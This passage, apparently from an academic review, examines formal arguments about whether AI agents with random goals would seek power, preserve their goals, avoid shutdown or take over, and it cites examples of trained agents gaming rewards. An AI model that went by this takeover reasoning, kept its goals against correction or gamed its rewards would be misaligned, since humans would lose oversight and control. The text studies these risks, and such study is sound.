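Carlsmith reaches a related conclusion without a formal model, in a later essay on when an AI would have reason to "go rogue", that is, to seek power in ways its developers did not intend. The essay says that discussions of instrumental convergence, including some of Carlsmith's own earlier work, have been too vague about incentives. Having *some* reason to want power is not enough, because the AI must prefer its best rogue option to its best alternative overall. That depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed and on four attitudes:

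- how satisfied the AI is with the best alternative
- how much it wants the power that success would bring
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way
- how much it dislikes the worlds in which it tries and fails

The classic argument for AI takeover, on Carlsmith's account, simplifies all this by assuming a superintelligent AI that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Its attitude to failure then hardly matters, because it almost certainly won't fail. Its scruples matter less too, since it can probably find a route that doesn't violate them. It only needs to see some benefit in having taken over, compared with the best alternative, and that requires only a very weak form of instrumental convergence.

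In the calculation above, this corresponds to *q* being very close to 1. But even the weak requirement can fail: the agent with one bad outcome gains nothing from absolute power. We can't learn from a theorem about random agents whether the same would be true of real AI systems, because that depends on their goals.

Carlsmith thinks the details of an AI's options and motives become important if takeover is not so easy. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives an example using money. Suppose an AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. If it values resources in direct proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to get it to cooperate. But if each extra dollar is worth less to it than the last, a much smaller offer may be enough. One such AI would accept about $394 if it believed there was a 51 percent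 chance that people would keep their promise to pay. With a different, much less risk-averse utility function, it would take about $3.94 million. No payment works if the AI is more confident of taking over than of being paid, so this approach also fails for systems powerful enough to be nearly certain of success.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible", but not inevitable, that the first superintelligent agent could easily take over if AI capabilities rose extremely fast. Somewhat weaker AIs would already exist, some helping to guard against the new one, and rival projects would also be advancing. That situation is closer to Tarsney's world of many rivals.

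But takeover could be easy even for AIs with rivals. Carlsmith points out that several AIs might easily take over by working together, or might each go rogue independently, and the classic argument could apply to them much as it does to a single agent. Tarsney's result about absolute power does not automatically carry over to a coalition, because members with different goals would have to share control, and none could then bring about whatever outcome it liked.

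### Does one agent's power reduce another's?

Even if we could reliably predict that agents will seek absolute power, it would not follow that they will take power away from people. Tarsney illustrates this with a group ordering a pizza. Everyone wants mushrooms and green peppers, but they are all so deferential that if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them has absolute power in his sense, because each could bring about any order with certainty, given how the others would respond, and each has this power without reducing anyone else's.

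This depends on the other agents giving way. Tarsney thinks that when agents want different things and refuse to defer, power must be at least partly competitive, because one agent can get what it wants only if the others cannot prevent it. He does not prove this or identify the conditions under which disempowering others would be a convergent instrumental goal.

Stavrianos, in a project that Turner supervised, proved a result about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is always a loss for the rest. Here, a player's power is the reward it can expect from its best response to the way the others actually play. The players' powers add up to at least the fixed total, and they equal it if and only if everyone is playing a best response (a Nash equilibrium).

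For example, suppose a win at chess is worth 1 and a loss −1, so that the rewards always add up to 0. Two beginners may both have the power to win, because good enough play would beat either of them. Their powers then add up to 2. As they improve, they become harder to beat, and the total falls towards 0. Stavrianos suggests that power becomes scarcer in this way as agents become more capable.

But people and AI systems need not be in complete conflict, so this result does not settle how much people would lose from an AI's power. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents which plan far ahead would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" seeking power disempowers others. The argument for catastrophe requires an answer to that question. It also requires, as Thorstad points out, a reason to expect agents to seek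 power on a scale that would permanently disempower humanity.

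## The assumption of random goals, and how other formal papers differ

Tarsney names the work of Turner and colleagues as the closest precedent for his positive results. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process, moving forever through a finite set of states. The next state depends only on the agent's present state and action, sometimes with an element of chance. Each state has a reward, and the agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, usually giving later ones less weight.

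In this model, a state's power is roughly the average reward per step that an agent starting there could get by acting optimally. The average covers many possible reward functions and excludes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can no longer influence. Suppose the agent can shut itself down permanently, enter a left room or enter a right room, and each room has two states. In the right room, it can stay in either state. In the left room, it can stay in one state but can visit the other only every second step. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a very patient agent has power 1/2 after shutdown, 7/12 in the left room and 2/3 in the right room.

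These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If only shutdown brought a reward, shutdown would have the most power. To get a more general result, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and count the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever function they start from, at least as many reassignments support the claim as oppose it. Suppose an agent can settle only in shutdown or in one of the right room's two states, and these three carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. A patient agent goes right under four of the six orders.

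Tarsney's symmetry condition makes all reassignments of a utility function equally likely, which turns this count into a probability. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count weights all reassignments equally, even though some may be more likely in practice.

Tarsney's agent can have any utility function over final outcomes, which need not be a sum of rewards. If an outcome describes a whole history, the agent might want to visit two places in a certain order, or gain nothing from a second visit. Rewards attached to states cannot express such preferences unless the states record the past. But Tarsney's framework excludes agents that never stop, because its decision trees are finite, and it has no numerical measure of power. It also has no direct counterpart to Turner and colleagues' results about where very patient agents settle. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward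 functions favour staying alive, because dying at once leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run patterns.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled an agent that allocates resources among separate regions of its environment and can gain new resources by doing so. Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) builds on Turner and colleagues' model.

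### Gallow's three biases

Gallow uses different probabilities. He represents an agent's desires by assigning a number to each possible world, and assumes that these numbers are independent and symmetric about a common average. His random agent is therefore equally likely to prefer either of two acts, because reflecting every number about the average gives an equally likely agent with the opposite preference.

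This reflection does not work for positions that leave the agent a further choice. Such a position is worth as much as its best available option, and reflection turns the best option into the worst. If one act secures *a* and another leaves a choice between *b* and *c*, an agent with independent, identically distributed utilities prefers the second act two-thirds of the time. So Gallow's even odds between acts are compatible with Tarsney's results about positions.

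Gallow counts an act as convergent if a random agent has more than a 1/*n* chance of choosing it from *n* acts. This condition is easy to meet when *n* is large. In his illustration with three acts, the favoured one has a 38 percent chance, so the agent will probably do something else. He finds three biases that meet the condition.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. If utilities are normally distributed, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its outcomes' squared probabilities. This is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for an even chance of two worlds and 0.5 for an even chance of four. A wider spread makes an act more likely to be the best or the worst of several. When there are only two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one, so this bias cannot show up in Tarsney's pairwise comparisons. Gallow doubts that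 the bias favours technology or cognitive enhancement, because their results are hard to predict.

Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. If it cares only about whether it gets *a* or *b*, keeping its desires is never worse, and is better if it prefers *b*. If it also cares whether its desires change, it compares one outcome (changing and getting *a*) with the better of two others, so with independent, identically distributed utilities it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the more general claim that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals, but Gallow's result assumes only that the agent judges the change by its present desires.

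The last bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. For example, an agent might see a new prize each day and have to either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With five prizes and independent, identically distributed utilities, it waits on the first day four times in five, because the first prize has a one in five chance of being its favourite.

The last two biases fit Tarsney's definitions. Keeping one's desires is superior by inclusion if only *a* and *b* matter, and by permuted inclusion if the change in desires matters too. Waiting for a later prize is also superior by permuted inclusion. But Gallow denies that a bias towards more choices is a bias towards survival, or towards power in any natural sense of the word.

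His example is Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play and run a 1 in 6 risk of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing opens up many later choices, so an agent with random goals is more likely to play than to stop. With independent normal utilities and many possible rounds, a rough calculation gives about a three in four chance of playing. But none of Tarsney's definitions ranks playing above stopping, because only stopping can guarantee a particular outcome. The example counts against equating power with the number of later choices, but Tarsney does not equate them.

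Much of the disagreement between Tarsney and Gallow is therefore about what "power" means. Tarsney uses it to mean having a wider range of lotteries available, while Gallow doubts that a bias towards more choices will lead an agent to secure its survival, gather resources or eliminate humans. They also disagree about substance, because Tarsney's claims about survival and resources rest on idealisations that Gallow would reject.

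### How finely to describe an outcome

The roulette example depends on the agent caring about when it stops or dies. An agent with random goals that cared only about whether it ended up alive or dead would be equally likely to prefer either outcome, and so equally likely to play or stop.

Gallow distinguishes "small world" decisions, in which different acts can lead to the same outcome, from "grand world" decisions, in which the outcomes record what the agent chose. He argues that real decisions are grand world decisions. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to take a break to repurpose humanity's atoms, so a description of the outcome without the break would be missing something the agent cares about.

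This has a large effect on Tarsney's definitions, which neither author works out. If outcomes record the choice, no lottery available after one option is available after the other, so inclusion never ranks the two options. The two sets of lotteries also have no interior, because every lottery in one set gives zero probability to the outcomes that follow the other option.

| Definition | Convergence if outcomes can overlap | Convergence if outcomes record the choice |
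|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Strict | Never applies |
| Interiority | Absolute | Never applies |
| Permuted inclusion, swaps only | Weak | Strict |
| Permuted interiority, swaps only | Strict | Never applies |

Permuted inclusion does better because some agents value the weaker option slightly above its copy but below one of the stronger option's extra lotteries, and these agents decide the comparison in the stronger option's favour. Restricting the relabellings to swaps makes no difference here, because any relabelling that carries one option's outcomes over to the other's has the same effect as a swap that exchanges them.

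Even so, permuted inclusion may miss what matters about the items on Bostrom's list. One objection to Gallow is that his models contain no actions resembling those items. His even odds are between one complete plan and another, but improving technology is a first step that many plans share. If 100 plans begin that way and one does not, and the plans' utilities are independent and identically distributed, the best plan has a 100 in 101 chance of beginning with technology. Gallow can reply that his results apply to every decision and that the bias he finds towards more choices covers this case. But technology can also make each action more effective without adding any actions.

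An agent in the middle of a line can move one step left or right, or first pick up a tool that makes every move ten steps long. If the positions have independent, identically distributed utilities, the agent is equally likely to want the tool or not. If nearby positions instead have similar utilities, which drift along the line like a random walk with normally distributed steps, the agent prefers the tool about 68 percent of the time, because utilities vary more at a distance and it can pick the better side. Gallow's independence assumption excludes this pattern, and so does Tarsney's symmetry condition, since shuffling the utilities along the line would destroy it. An observer who expects similar outcomes to have similar value to an agent is therefore less ignorant than either paper assumes.

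### Relabelled goals and actual agents

Thorstad objects more directly to reasoning from relabelled goals. He criticizes Turner and colleagues and does not discuss Tarsney's paper, so the applications to Tarsney below extend his argument.

Thorstad separates three claims. "Goal Realization" holds that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" holds that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

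Tarsney's propositions concern choices, so they support a version of Goal Pursuit, limited to random agents and to positions that his definitions rank. An agent's scruples do not refute them. If the agent cares whether it got its money by robbery, outcomes must be defined to include this, and a rich robber then no longer has every option that an honest person has. But none of the propositions is about other agents, so they do not support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit without further premises.

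In his next objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' example with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move among but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of either room, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would instead see Dreamland's states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown also relies on counting states.

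Permuted inclusion has the same problem. Suppose one option lets an agent secure any of ten outcomes in the outside world, and another lets it count sheep to any of 1,000 different totals. Permuted inclusion ranks the second option higher, and an agent with independent, identically distributed utilities chooses it 99 percent of the time. If we treat all sheep-counting as one outcome, the figure falls to 9 percent.

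Inclusion and interiority avoid the Dreamland problem, because being able to count more sheep doesn't give an agent the lotteries available in the outside world. Absolute power avoids it too, since an agent that can bring about any outcome can also count sheep. However, inclusion and interiority require outcomes to be described coarsely enough to overlap. An observer who accepts Gallow's case for fine descriptions is left with only permuted inclusion, which is vulnerable to the Dreamland problem.

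Thorstad also argues that facts about relabelled goals are little help in predicting how a given agent will behave, since it acts on its own goals. They would matter if the agent could easily have had the relabelled goals instead. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and doubts that he could easily have had the reverse values. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, three-quarters of the relabellings favour a crime, but he is hardly more likely to have become a criminal. He expects that an intelligent system that can learn values from reasonably good training could not easily have had the relabelled goals either.

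This charge applies to Tarsney's symmetry condition. Propositions 3 and 4 (with swaps) remain true of random agents but are a poor guide to agents whose designers have influenced their goals. It does not apply to Propositions 1 and 2, because their proofs do not use symmetry.

### Evidence from trained systems

Training sometimes produces goals nobody intended. Thorstad cites an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. These goals are mistaken but closely related to the intended ones. Under a symmetric distribution, hoarding keys would be no more likely than any other relabelling of the intended goal. Thorstad adds that such cases often involve very simple systems, and reports that the language model GPT-4o refused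 to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This refusal is weak evidence of what the model would do given the chance.

Turner and colleagues accept that an observer of real systems knows something about their goals, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. If designers can influence a system's goals but not reliably control them, neither random goals nor dependable alignment describes the situation well. Gallow concludes that judging the danger will require empirical work on what desires, if any, future AI systems are likely to have.

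### Expected utility and attitudes to actions

Even an agent with random goals might not maximize expected utility. One argument that advanced agents will maximize it is that agents that don't are vulnerable to sure losses, and optimization would penalize and so eliminate this vulnerability. Tarsney is sceptical of such arguments, and assumes that agents maximize expected utility partly because this is standard in the field.

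Proposition 2 needs much weaker assumptions than expected utility theory. It would hold for any agent that ranks all lotteries, has a favourite option in the smaller set, sticks to its plans and always welcomes a shift of probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Many agents that are more averse to risk than expected utility theory allows meet these conditions. Sticking to plans matters because an agent that expects to give in to temptation may prefer a smaller set of options, as when someone on a diet keeps no cake in the house. Proposition 4 depends more heavily on expected utility because its proof blends two utility functions.

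The agent must also be able to find its best strategy. Turner and colleagues point out that some sequence of actions would lead a person to buy the winning lottery ticket, though it seems wrong to say the person has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of power that counts only the policies an agent would actually come up with. Tarsney's trees can represent the lottery as a chance event, but they have no separate way to represent an agent that overlooks a good strategy.

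Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a different problem for Bostrom's version of the thesis, which relies on the idea that acquiring resources "promotes" almost any goal. Sharadin argues that neither of two leading accounts of promotion, one based on probability and the other on fit, supports the alarming conclusion. Tarsney's version does not need an account of promotion, because it predicts choices from expected utilities, regardless of what gives an agent a reason to act.

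Finally, Tarsney's agents care only about outcomes, whereas a real agent might dislike the act of seeking power. He concedes that an arbitrarily strong dislike would rule out absolute convergence. But he thinks weak and strict convergence may still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to seeking power than an attraction to it.

A simple calculation supports him but also suggests that the surviving claim may predict little. Suppose greater power would gain an agent 2 percent of the difference in utility between its best and worst outcomes, and its attitude to the act of seeking power adds or subtracts up to 10 percent of that difference, with every value in that range equally likely. The agent then seeks power 60 percent of the time. If its attitude can add or subtract up to 100 percent, it seeks power 51 percent of the time.

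Developers who train a system to dislike seeking power are trying to make aversion more likely than attraction. If they shift the narrower range down by 5 points, to −15 to +5 percent, the agent seeks power only 35 percent of the time.
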